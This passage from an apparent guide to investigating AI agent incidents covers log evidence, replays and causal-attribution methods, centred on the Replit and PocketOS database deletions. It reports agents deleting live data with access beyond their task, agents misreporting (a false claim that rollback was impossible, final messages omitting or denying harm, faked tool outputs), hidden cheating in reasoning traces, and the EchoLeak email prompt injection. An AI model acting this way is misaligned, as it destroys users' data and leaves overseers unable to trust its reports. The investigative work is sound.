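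Logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. A reviewer who asks five weeks after an incident may be too late. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs, while developers keep the complete ones for investigators, and keep them longer where agents do riskier work, such as spending users' money. This is a sensible compromise on privacy, but it works only if someone outside the company has the right to see the unredacted logs.

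When evidence is secret, investigators may be unable to tell which of two different explanations is right. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had treated the hidden text as a trusted request or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the documentation of Microsoft's defences.

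When a company does supply records, the reviewer should ask how it selected them. Wijk and colleagues first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board where the attack developed. The investigators substantially revised their report over successive visits. They also tested for gaps by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of agents' activity on the board, but that the transcripts themselves contained only a little over 90% of it, because many had pieces missing.

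About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents had faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones. Where possible, a reviewer should compare the agent's transcript with a record that the agent could not write to, such as the log of an outside service the agent contacted.

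### The agent's own account

After the Replit deletion, Lemkin questioned the agent, and its replies became the best-known part of the story. They included "This was a catastrophic failure on my part", quoted by Fortune, and a claim, reported by Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to rate the disaster, it gave a score of 95 out of 100.

The agent also wrote that a rollback was impossible, which Lemkin found to be wrong. Hackaday nevertheless reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with AI-generated text, lists "permanent data loss". Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database had he known what he later learned.

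A reviewer should break a confession like this into separate claims. Database logs can show that a command ran, and the project file can show that the command broke a written rule, but neither can show that the agent "panicked". A language model asked to explain an earlier action generates new text from the conversation, and if that conversation contains a deleted database and an angry customer, an apology is a likely continuation. Lemkin had pressed hard for one. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* reports that Lemkin even asked the agent to write a grovelling letter to Replit's support team.

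The blog AI Weirdness gives a sillier example of a question leading a model to its answer. The blogger asked ChatGPT to revisit its advice that a startup should hire a giraffe as chief executive, which it had never given. The blog criticizes people, including journalists, for treating the resulting explanations and apologies as if the model were reflecting on something it had done.

Without pressure, agents' reports can fail in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents as offline tests and used code, rather than the agent's own account, to decide whether harm had occurred. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm. The same happened in 18 of 49 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

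Reasoning traces are somewhat better evidence because the model writes them before it acts, but they are still incomplete. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, another model examined 164 harmful sessions and found none in which the agent named the hazard in its text before acting, although an earlier tool output had shown the hazard in 64 of them. A warning may therefore have been in the context even if the trace never mentions it.

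If a second model reads the transcripts, its summaries may also adopt the perspective of the agent under review. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for this and found that it happened often. An agent's explanation, or another model's summary of it, is best treated as a lead to check by other means.

### Replaying the same context

The best such check, where possible, is replay. The reviewer restores the context from just before the harmful action, runs the same model from that point many times, and counts how often it repeats the action.

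Suppose the model repeats the action in 95 of 100 runs. Using the Wilson interval, the true rate is then probably between 89% and 98%, and the action is the model's normal response to that context. If the count is 3 in 100, the true rate is probably between 1% and 8%, and chance played a large part in the incident. The incident can still be foreseeable, because a deployer whose agents face the same situation 10,000 times a month should expect about 300 failures. That is a strong reason for a safeguard that does not depend on the model.

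Neither number is enough to divide the fault between the user and the model. A rate of 95% could mean that the user had asked for the deletion, or that the model reliably disregards a clear prohibition. To tell which, the reviewer has to change one part of the context and rerun the model. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) automates a version of this by resampling a single step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

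A few harmless reruns prove little. If the harmful action occurs in 3% of runs, five reruns will all be harmless 86% of the time, and it takes about 99 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once. Wang and colleagues calculate that no harm in 15 runs is still compatible with a rate of about 20%, and no harm in 30 runs with about 11%.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) shows the same thing in practice. The study repeated, five times each, 152 instructions that had led an agent running Claude 4.5 Haiku to do harm. Harm recurred at least once for 87.5% of the instructions, but only 57.6% of the individual runs were harmful. A single rerun would therefore have shown no harm about four times in ten.

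Wang and colleagues had the same model redo the first harmful step of 208 harmful sessions five times each, with nothing changed. Only 14 sessions met their definition of a rare slip, in which the model repeated the harm in fewer than three of the five attempts and in none of three more. The sessions came from tests built around a known hazard, so the share of slips among everyday incidents may be different.

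They also rebuilt the Replit incident. In their version, a user reports a bug during a code freeze, and the project's tests share a database with the live site, so running the tests wipes 1,206 records. In a matched control, the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that a shared database can lead to such a deletion, but weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin, because the researchers used newer models and had to fill in missing details, and because in Hackaday's account the agent ran a database "push" command, not tests. The surrounding product also mattered, as both commercial coding tools in which Wang and colleagues ran the same test, three times each, asked for permission and deleted nothing.

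### What can spoil a replay

The most obvious problem is that the model may have changed since the failure. In 51 of the 108 replications that Wang and colleagues built, none of five current models did any harm. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of those 51, with nothing else changed. A test of the current version can therefore appear to clear an earlier model that is no longer in use. Sometimes nobody can run the original model. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unavailable to Wijk and colleagues, and OpenAI says its own researchers could not use it either.

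Missing context does similar damage. Wang and colleagues never reproduced the harm in 12 of their 108 replications. Seven of the 12 involved destructive actions or cloud operations, including a version of the incident with Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. The public reports gave the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool outputs that led to it, so the researchers had to guess the rest. Their failure to reproduce the harm does not show that the reports were wrong.

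A copy can also look complete when it is not. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed program in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the position of the random number generator, and once it was restored, every copy matched the original run. A reviewer who compared the replays only with each other would have missed the problem. The paper adds that exact replay may be unavailable for models that a company hosts, in which case the reviewer has to compare rates over many runs.

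However, not every mismatch between a replay and the original run matters. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in a simulated set of apps. With the recorded settings, 42 replays passed all their checks. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every step, 68 passed. Most of the extra failures without the reset came from differences in the text of login tokens, and nearly all of those runs reached the same final state as the originals when allowed to continue.

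### Interviewing the people involved

Witnesses also need to be questioned carefully, and the Replit conversation is a good example of how not to do it. The reviewer should interview the user alone, within a day or two, and before showing them the log, to limit hindsight bias. It helps to explain who will read the answers and whether they could lead to disciplinary action.

An open request works best at the start, such as "Take me through what you were doing, from when you opened the tool." The reviewer can then go back over particular moments with questions such as "What was on the screen?", "What did you expect to happen when you pressed 'approve'?" and "Had you seen that message before, and what happened then?" A reviewer who asks "Why did you ignore the warning?" assumes that a warning appeared, that the user saw it and that they chose to disregard it. Asking "What, if anything, did the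 screen show about deleting files?" avoids these assumptions.

The reviewer should bring out the log and ask about any differences only after that. Both versions belong in the file. If the log shows a warning that the user does not remember, the user may be mistaken or protecting themselves, or the warning may have been easy to miss. Testing the screen later can help decide which explanation is right.

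The engineers who set the permissions and designed the approval step deserve the same questions, as do the people who supplied the data. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets they were using.

### When the evidence is missing

Some questions will stay open, and the report should mark them "undetermined" and give the reason. Liu and Lu, for example, recorded each comparison as a match, a difference or an unknown. When a run stopped before they could inspect its final state, they did not count the state as different.

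Readers need to know why evidence is missing so they can judge whether it could still turn up. A company can later release approval-screen logs it has withheld, but not logs it never kept. If a party has redacted material, the reviewer should state whether that material could have changed the conclusions, as Wijk and colleagues did at the top of their report. An unanswered question about one party does not establish that another was at fault.

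On the public evidence, entries for the Replit deletion might read:

- **Action:** Established. Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent deleted production data.
- **Data loss:** Temporary. Lemkin recovered the data.
- **Whether the freeze instruction was in the model's context when it acted:** Undetermined. The full conversation is not public, and the agent's later statement is not enough to settle it.
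- **What the user could see about the shared database:** Undetermined. The published accounts do not describe that part of the screen.
- **Why the model ran the command:** Undetermined. The only direct explanation came from the agent under hostile questioning, and the published replication used a reconstructed context and different models.

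## Tracing how model, user, deployer and developer contributed

After securing the evidence, an investigator has to connect it to the harm. Several methods can do this. They produce different kinds of findings, which are easiest to compare by applying all the methods to the same incident.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes, when it found that some credentials did not match. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that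 hosted PocketOS's data. The command took about nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete storage. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and believed everything newer was gone.

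Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. He says the delete command also spread to the backups and made them look unavailable. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, he adds, but he does not say which copy it used. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss". The harm was more accurately a weekend without current data and the work of rebuilding bookings by hand.

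Some coverage also misidentified the companies involved. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, the coding tool PocketOS was using. Anthropic developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page and the product's Slack listing both list Anysphere as Cursor's developer. The difference matters because a finding about approval steps would be for Anysphere to act on, and one about training for Anthropic.

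PocketOS was the deployer, and one of its staff was presumably the user. Railway only supplied the service that the agent's command reached, so it was not a developer, deployer or user of the AI system. An investigator who considered only the usual parties would leave out Railway, which made the most immediate repair.

Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that the one in this case had account-wide access, though he concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. *Empty Pockets*, a post on the software-failure blog The Daily WTF, reports from a hands-on test that a token's scope depends on where in the product the user creates it, and that even the narrowest token can do anything within one environment. Both men seem to be partly right, since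 narrower tokens existed, but PocketOS could not have made one that could only change domains.

### The but-for test

The but-for test gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a harm would still have happened if a realistic alternative had replaced a given condition.

The model, PocketOS and Railway each supplied at least one condition without which the harm from PocketOS's weekend without data would have been much smaller. The deletion would not have happened without the agent's command, which would probably have failed if the file had not contained a usable token. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours. If Railway had offered the same option for commands sent by software, the outage would have lasted only until someone noticed. A recent backup with another company would also have shortened it.

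However, the test counts too many conditions as causes, including the mismatched credentials and PocketOS's decision to host its data with Railway. In practice, people reserve the word "cause" for conditions that seem abnormal to them. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) builds this into a formal model, in which how normal a condition seems depends on how often it occurs, whether it conforms to moral rules, and whether it follows an agreed convention. When a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, people may call the belt a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but blame the force of the crash if it met the standard, even though the belt may have broken in the same way in both cases.

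Whether Railway's immediate deletion looks like a cause or a background condition can depend on what it is compared with. The Daily WTF notes that most cloud providers do not ask for confirmation when software sends a delete command with valid credentials. Railway's design looks ordinary compared with theirs, but anomalous compared with Railway's own dashboard. An investigator who calls the design "the cause" should say which comparison they are using.

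The law also adds norms to the test. In an example Halpern takes from legal theory, Anne negligently spills petrol. If Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne's act is a cause of the fire. If Bob maliciously throws the cigarette in, the law does not treat her act as a cause, although in both cases the fire would not have happened without the spill.

The answer also depends on which alternative the investigator has in mind. "The token was too broad" could describe several different conditions. If PocketOS had used a token for a single workspace, the deletion would still have gone ahead, assuming the database was in that workspace. According to The Daily WTF's account, a token for the production environment alone would also have allowed it. A token restricted to staging would have blocked the command, but it could not have managed the live domains. So the investigator should write out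 the alternative in full, such as "a token that could change domains and nothing else", and check whether it was available at the time.

The but-for test can also clear everyone. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the example of a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made the difference, so by the but-for test nobody caused the victory. A similar problem would have arisen at PocketOS if a second file had contained another all-powerful token. If either token had been missing, the agent would probably have found the other, so each would fail the test, and an investigator might conclude that leaving tokens in files did no harm. An investigator can avoid this mistake by removing conditions in combination as well as one at a time.

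### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

The but-for test can only assess conditions that someone has already thought of. The framework by Ezell and colleagues is more useful for generating candidate conditions. It uses the logs, system documents and tool records that an investigator has collected to produce three groups of hypotheses.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use: how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Cognitive errors are the failures that lead most directly to the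 harm. The framework sorts them by whether the agent failed to notice something, misunderstood it, chose badly or carried out its choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

For PocketOS, the framework suggests these hypotheses:

- **System: the prompt may have left a gap.** Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent had deleted storage through a web request. Crane treats this as a broken rule, but read literally, the rule did not cover the action. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which fits the event better.
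- **System: training may have made the agent too ready to work around obstacles.** Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab offers evidence for or against this.
- **Context: the agent had access that the task did not require.** Both companies' accounts support this.
- **Cognition: the agent may have assumed that the deletion would affect only staging.** This would be a failure of understanding. If it had recognised the volume as live and deleted it anyway, the failure would lie in its choice. The only published support for either version is the agent's answer under questioning, so the point remains undetermined.

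The two versions of the cognition hypothesis call for different fixes. Clearer labels on storage volumes might help an agent that misunderstood what it was deleting, but they would do little to stop one that understood.

The categories overlap, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an agent's reward function is part of the system, but it also encodes the task. They advise analysts to put such a factor in the category that best helps identify a fix, or in both. This is reasonable for preventing a repeat of the failure, but it makes counts of factors in each category unreliable, because two careful reviewers could classify the same fact differently.

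A more serious weakness is that the framework describes everything from the agent's position. It treats PocketOS's practice of keeping a powerful token in a file and Railway's design for deleting backups as "context", rather than as choices the two companies made. Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS, the aviation scheme with separate levels for supervision and organisational influences, as a model, but their own framework has no such levels. An investigator who relied on it alone could explain the agent's behaviour well but say little about the people who gave it access.

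### Control structures: STAMP and CAST

Organisations are at the centre of the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson set out in *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control, where most older models treat it as a chain of events. It rests on three ideas:

- A **safety constraint** is something the system must never allow, such as one command permanently removing a customer's live data.
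- The **control structure** is a map of who can direct whom, and what information comes back.
- A **process model** is a controller's picture of the thing it controls. A controller can be a person, a company, a regulator or a piece of software.

Dobbe writes that a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results and an adequate model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when that model does not match reality. The controller may then act unsafely, fail to act, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

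Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) applies STAMP after an incident. The investigator lists the events closest to the loss, names the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, and draws the control structure. She then works upward from the equipment to the people and organisations, asking what each controller was supposed to prevent, what it did, what information it had and why its action seemed right at the time. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), investigators have used CAST on the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. The paper proposes that AI developers use a related method, STPA, to draw the control structure in advance, so that investigators can start from it after an incident.

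A short version for PocketOS might look like this:

| Controller | What it controlled | What it knew or assumed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Commands sent from the user's machine | The token worked; it later wrote that it had assumed only staging was at risk | A check on what the volume held |
| PocketOS | Where tokens lay, what the agent could reach, extra backups | The token was for domains | Knowledge of the token's real reach; a recent copy elsewhere |
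| Anysphere | Approval steps in Cursor | Users approve terminal commands unless they turn approval off | Undetermined without PocketOS's settings |
| Railway | Tokens, deletions and backups | A valid token meant that the customer wanted the command | An undo option for commands sent by software; a clear display of each token's reach |
| Anthropic | The model's training | Undetermined | Undetermined |

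The row for Anysphere depends on a setting that neither company has published. In October 2025, Cursor's *Agent Security* page stated that terminal commands needed approval by default, but that users could let the agent run everything without asking. Someone at PocketOS may have approved the deletion or turned approval off earlier, or the approval step may have failed. The Daily WTF includes the PocketOS team among those who turn such protections off, but gives no evidence.

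No component broke. The token was valid, and Railway's interface ran an authenticated command as it always had. Abdelwahab explains that customers' deployment scripts relied on this behaviour. In Railway's process model, callers knew why they were sending a command, and that became less accurate as more customers handed the work to agents. The case fits a general lesson Dobbe takes from Leveson, that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system.

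Crane reports that when he told Railway's chief executive about the deletion in a public post, the reply included "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." If the quotation is accurate, even the person with the most authority over the product seems to have misunderstood what it allowed. The companies also relied on each other without knowing it, since PocketOS depended on Railway for its recent backups and Railway depended on its customers to guard their tokens. A but-for test of single conditions would probably not reveal either finding.

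Several proposals for AI build on STAMP. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) examines each component of a control structure for ways that people could lose control of an AI system, including through failures of governance. How well the method transfers to AI is still an open question. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that developers often specify AI systems through examples, whereas older control software followed written procedures. The PocketOS table has a row for the agent, for instance, but nobody can look up the agent's process model in a specification.

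*Unsafe at any AUC* also warns that an analysis is valid only within the frame its author chose, and that a more detailed frame makes it easier to mistake a system that passes the analysis for a safe one. Likewise, after an accident, a neat diagram of five controllers can suggest that there were only five. The method does not specify where to stop, and an investigator could go on to the investors who wanted Railway to grow or the regulators who set no rules for backups.

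CAST is designed not to identify a single root cause. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, calls the search for one "root cause seduction" because it gives investigators an illusion of control while they fix symptoms and the same accident happens again. The drawback of CAST is that it produces a long list of inadequate controls with no indication of which to fix first.

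### Tool-in-loop attribution

A method from medicine deals with that problem by requiring each review to end with an assigned repair. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences to learn from cases that went badly, and Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose an equivalent for clinical AI in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*. In what they call tool-in-loop attribution, reviewers look for the point where risk entered or spread, rather than choosing between blaming the AI system and blaming the clinician. They trace a path from the patient's situation and the input, through the output, how the screen presented it and how the clinician read it, to the action, the consequence and the institution's response.

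The clinician who reports a case fills in twelve fields, including the tool, the input, the output and the actual or potential harm. The most useful field is probably "expected safe output", because the reviewer has to specify what the tool should have done rather than just say "the AI got it wrong". Investigators add the model version, logs and other technical details if they can get them. Reviewers then classify the event by trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action, and assign the action an owner and a deadline.

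One of the five examples concerns methotrexate, a drug for which confusing weekly with daily dosing can be dangerous. The trigger was an incomplete medication history and the patient's report of daily dosing, which was based on a pill bottle from elsewhere. The mechanism was that the AI system deferred to that source. The pathway was an unsafe recommendation that a clinician might have accepted. The proposed repairs include a fixed software check on how often the patient takes the drug, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills.

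Two clinicians classified all five cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that other reviewers would agree, because the cases were illustrations and the raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors.

The examples also show how the method can mislead. In all five, the "mechanism" is something the model failed to do, such as recognise a drug interaction or calculate a child's dose, while most of the repairs are to checks and workflow around the model. Someone who counted only the mechanisms would conclude that the model was at fault every time, the kind of verdict Mui and colleagues wanted to avoid. A review can prevent this by recording more than one mechanism and the step where each arose.

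For PocketOS, the trigger would be the mismatched credentials, and the expected safe output would be a message reporting them to the user. The mechanisms would include at least the agent's unrequested deletion and Railway's immediate execution of it. The pathway would end at the rental counters on Saturday morning. However, the method assumes that a person reads the AI system's output and then decides what to do. If the agent could run commands without approval, PocketOS had no such step, and the reviewer should record its absence as a finding rather than look for a user's misjudgement.

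### Why causes do not add up to shares

None of these methods gives a percentage, but readers often want one. A manager may ask whether the incident was "mostly" the user's fault, and the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues divided blame into points out of 100. Formal measures of causal contribution exist, but their results cannot serve as shares of fault, as trying them out shows.

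Chockler and Halpern begin by repairing the but-for test. In their definition, a factor can be a cause even if removing it alone would have changed nothing, as long as the outcome would have depended on it under some other circumstances. In the 11–0 election, any one vote would have been decisive if five of the others had gone the other way. They then define a factor's degree of responsibility as

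1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six winning voters would have been decisive already, so k would be 0 and the degree 1. A factor that was not a cause scores 0.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. To apply it to a harm, one lists the factors in every possible order, adds them one at a time and notes which factor's addition produces the harm in each order. A factor's value is the fraction of orders in which it does so. The values add up to 1 if the factors together are enough to produce the harm.

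Three cases show how the measures differ. In the first, a model proposes a harmful command (M) and a user approves it (U), and the harm requires both. In the second, a model uses the wrong formula for a dose (M) and a user types in the wrong weight (U), and either mistake alone makes the dose dangerous. In the third, a model proposes deleting a database (M), the approval prompt does not name the database (P), and the user approves blindly (B). Preventing the deletion at the approval step required both a clear prompt and an attentive user, so the harm requires M and at least one of P and B.

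| Structure of the harm (all factors occur) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| M and U are both necessary | M 1, U 1 | M 1/2, U 1/2 |
| Either M or U is enough | M 1/2, U 1/2 | M 1/2, U 1/2 |
| M is necessary, with at least one of P and B | M 1, P 1/2, B 1/2 | M 2/3, P 1/6, B 1/6 |

In the last row, M is decisive as things stand, so its degree is 1. P becomes decisive only if B is removed, which is one change, so its degree is 1/2. The same is true of B if P is removed. The Shapley value is calculated over the six possible orders of the three factors. M completes the harm in the four orders where it comes second or third. P completes it only in the order M, P, B, and B only in the order M, B, P.

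Degrees of responsibility cannot be read as percentages, because they do not have to add up to 1. In the top row they add up to 2. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the model's share in the last row is 50%, compared with 67% under Shapley, even though both calculations use the same facts and neither formula is wrong.

Shapley values look like percentages, but they are identical for the top two rows, which differ in a way that matters for safety. If both factors are necessary for the harm, removing either one prevents it, but if either factor is enough, preventing it requires removing both. Degrees of responsibility distinguish the two cases.

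Both measures also depend on how the investigator divides up the event. Suppose she lists three necessary conditions for PocketOS's weekend without data: the agent's command, the token PocketOS left in a file and Railway's lack of an undo option. The Shapley value of each is one third. If she adds, as a separate condition, that Railway's system made the backups look unavailable, each of the four conditions gets a quarter and Railway's total rises to a half. If she also adds that PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere, PocketOS and Railway get two fifths each, and the agent's share falls to one fifth although its behaviour is the same.

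Adding detail to a model can even remove a cause. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Both throws count as causes in a model that records only who threw, but only Suzy's counts if the model also records whose rock hit. Similarly, if the user never read the approval prompt, the missing name could not have misled anyone, and a model detailed enough to record this would lower the prompt's degree from 1/2 to 0. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model describes the events better. That is fair, but an incident report that gives only a percentage leaves out the model, so readers cannot judge whether the model fits the events.

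The formula is also open to dispute. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests alternatives such as 1/2^k, which would cut each voter's degree of responsibility in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. He cites experiments which suggest that people assign responsibility roughly as the original formula does, and later ones in which they also considered how many different ways a factor could become decisive. Such findings do not show that people's intuitions are fair.

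Causal contribution leaves out what each party knew, which is its most important gap. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over all the situations a person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

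In the PocketOS case, the real dispute is over which beliefs to use when calculating the staff's blame. If they saw no chance that a domain token could delete storage, as Crane implies, their degree of blame for leaving it in a file is zero. It could be much higher if the calculation uses what they should have known after reading Railway's documentation. The formula works with either set of beliefs and gives no way to choose between them. Chockler and Halpern say that arguing for one or the other is a lawyer's job. They also leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which they consider necessary for moral questions.

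A statement such as "70% user, 30% AI" combines a causal model, a formula and a view about what people ought to have known. It can be useful, for instance when two companies need to settle a bill, but it is a decision about how to divide the cost, and an investigator should not present it as a measurement. An investigator who must give a figure should list the factors behind it and explain the standard used for each party. Otherwise it is better to label each factor "necessary", "sufficient together with" other named factors, or "undetermined".

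### Ranking factors by what someone could change

Investigators still have to decide what to fix first. A practical way they can rank the factors is to consider who could have changed each one, what the change would have cost, and how much it would reduce the chance or severity of a repeat. The costs and effects below are estimates from the published accounts, and the most promising changes are listed first.

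| Factor | Who could change it | Cost | Effect on recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands from software deleted data immediately | Railway | Low; the dashboard already had a delay | Large for all Railway customers; an outage could still last until someone noticed |
| An account-wide token lay in a project file | PocketOS | Low | Large at PocketOS, none elsewhere |
| No recent copy outside Railway | PocketOS | Moderate and continuing | Would not stop a deletion, but would shorten outages from many causes |
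| The setup process did not make a token's reach clear | Railway | Moderate; more for domain-only tokens | Moderate, because customers would still have to choose well |
| The agent may have run commands without approval | PocketOS, Anysphere | Frequent interruptions | Uncertain; users may approve without reading |
| The model deleted data nobody had asked it to delete | Anthropic | Unknown | Potentially the widest, but hard to verify |

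Railway made the change at the top of the table within a week. On 1 May, it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions sent by software would be reversible for 48 hours, and cited an AI agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. This protection works regardless of which model a customer uses or what the agent was trying to do. However, an agent with an account-wide token could still read private data or change settings.

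The model ranks last, even though the agent's command was necessary for the harm, because people outside Anthropic know little about how hard it would be to change the model's behaviour or what effect the change would have. Evidence from replays could move it up. If the same model deleted the volume in 95 of 100 runs from the same context, and a small change in training reduced that to 1 in 100, the model might become the best place to act.

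The party that can most easily prevent a repeat may have done nothing wrong, so this ranking does not measure guilt. Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a web page and an agent follows them. The attacker is the guiltiest party, but the deployer is better placed to prevent a repeat, by blocking the page or limiting what the agent can reach. In the PocketOS case, Railway's design followed what The Daily WTF describes as common practice, and the fact that it was easy to improve does not show that Railway had been negligent. Skipping an easy precaution is harder to excuse, but only if the party had reason to know the precaution was needed. PocketOS could have removed its token in minutes. Whether it should have done so depends on what a competent small company would have known about Railway's tokens in April 2026, and on how clearly Railway had explained them to PocketOS.

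## Telling a user's mistake from one the design invited

Someone at PocketOS left a powerful token in a project file, and Railway's setup process had not made it obvious how much the token could do. Both facts pass the but-for test, so an investigator cannot use the test to determine whether the user was careless, the product was confusing, or both. To determine that, she needs to know what position the user was in.

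### Questions to ask about the user

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, ask what a person could know, see, stop and undo when an agent failed. (This is a different team from the one that rebuilt the Replit deletion.) Two more questions are whether the developer or deployer could have foreseen the mistake and whether many people make it.

| Question | Suggests the user's own mistake | Suggests a mistake the design invited |
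|---|---|---|
| What could the user know? | Someone had told them about this particular risk | The risk appeared only in documentation that the task gave them no reason to open |
| What could they see? | The screen named the file and the action | The screen showed "Run command?" and little else |
| What could they stop? | The action waited for their decision | The action finished before anyone could react |
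| What could they undo? | A working undo option that they left unused | Nothing, because the action destroyed what a recovery needed |
| Was the mistake foreseeable? | Nobody had reason to expect it | Complaints, tests or common sense pointed to it |
| Do others make it? | Comparable users get it right | Comparable users get it wrong too |

For a single incident, some answers will often implicate the user and others the design. For example, a user may have ignored a clear warning about an action that the product should have made reversible anyway.

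An investigator can test the last row by giving the same task and screen to comparable people who have not heard about the incident, which turns the substitution test into a small experiment. As with replays of a model, it proves little if a few people avoid the mistake. Even a rare mistake is foreseeable if enough people see the screen.

It also matters who makes the mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a director of alignment at Meta who watched an agent built on OpenClaw start deleting her Gmail inbox. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but none worked. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She saw the problem and tried to stop it, so more training would probably not have saved the emails.

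### From "user error" to "use error"

Makers of medical devices have argued about this distinction for three decades. In 1995 William Hyman published a trade journal editorial titled "The Issue Is 'Use,' Not 'User,' Error". John Bethune, the journal's editor at the time, recalls that Hyman wanted manufacturers to work on usability instead of blaming users. Regulators and standards bodies later adopted the term "use error".

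The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a use error as something a user did, or failed to do, that differed from what the manufacturer expected and led to a result the user did not expect. The result must have caused harm or been capable of it. Device failure may have contributed but must not be the only cause. The definition does not mention carelessness, so recording a use error is not a finding about fault.

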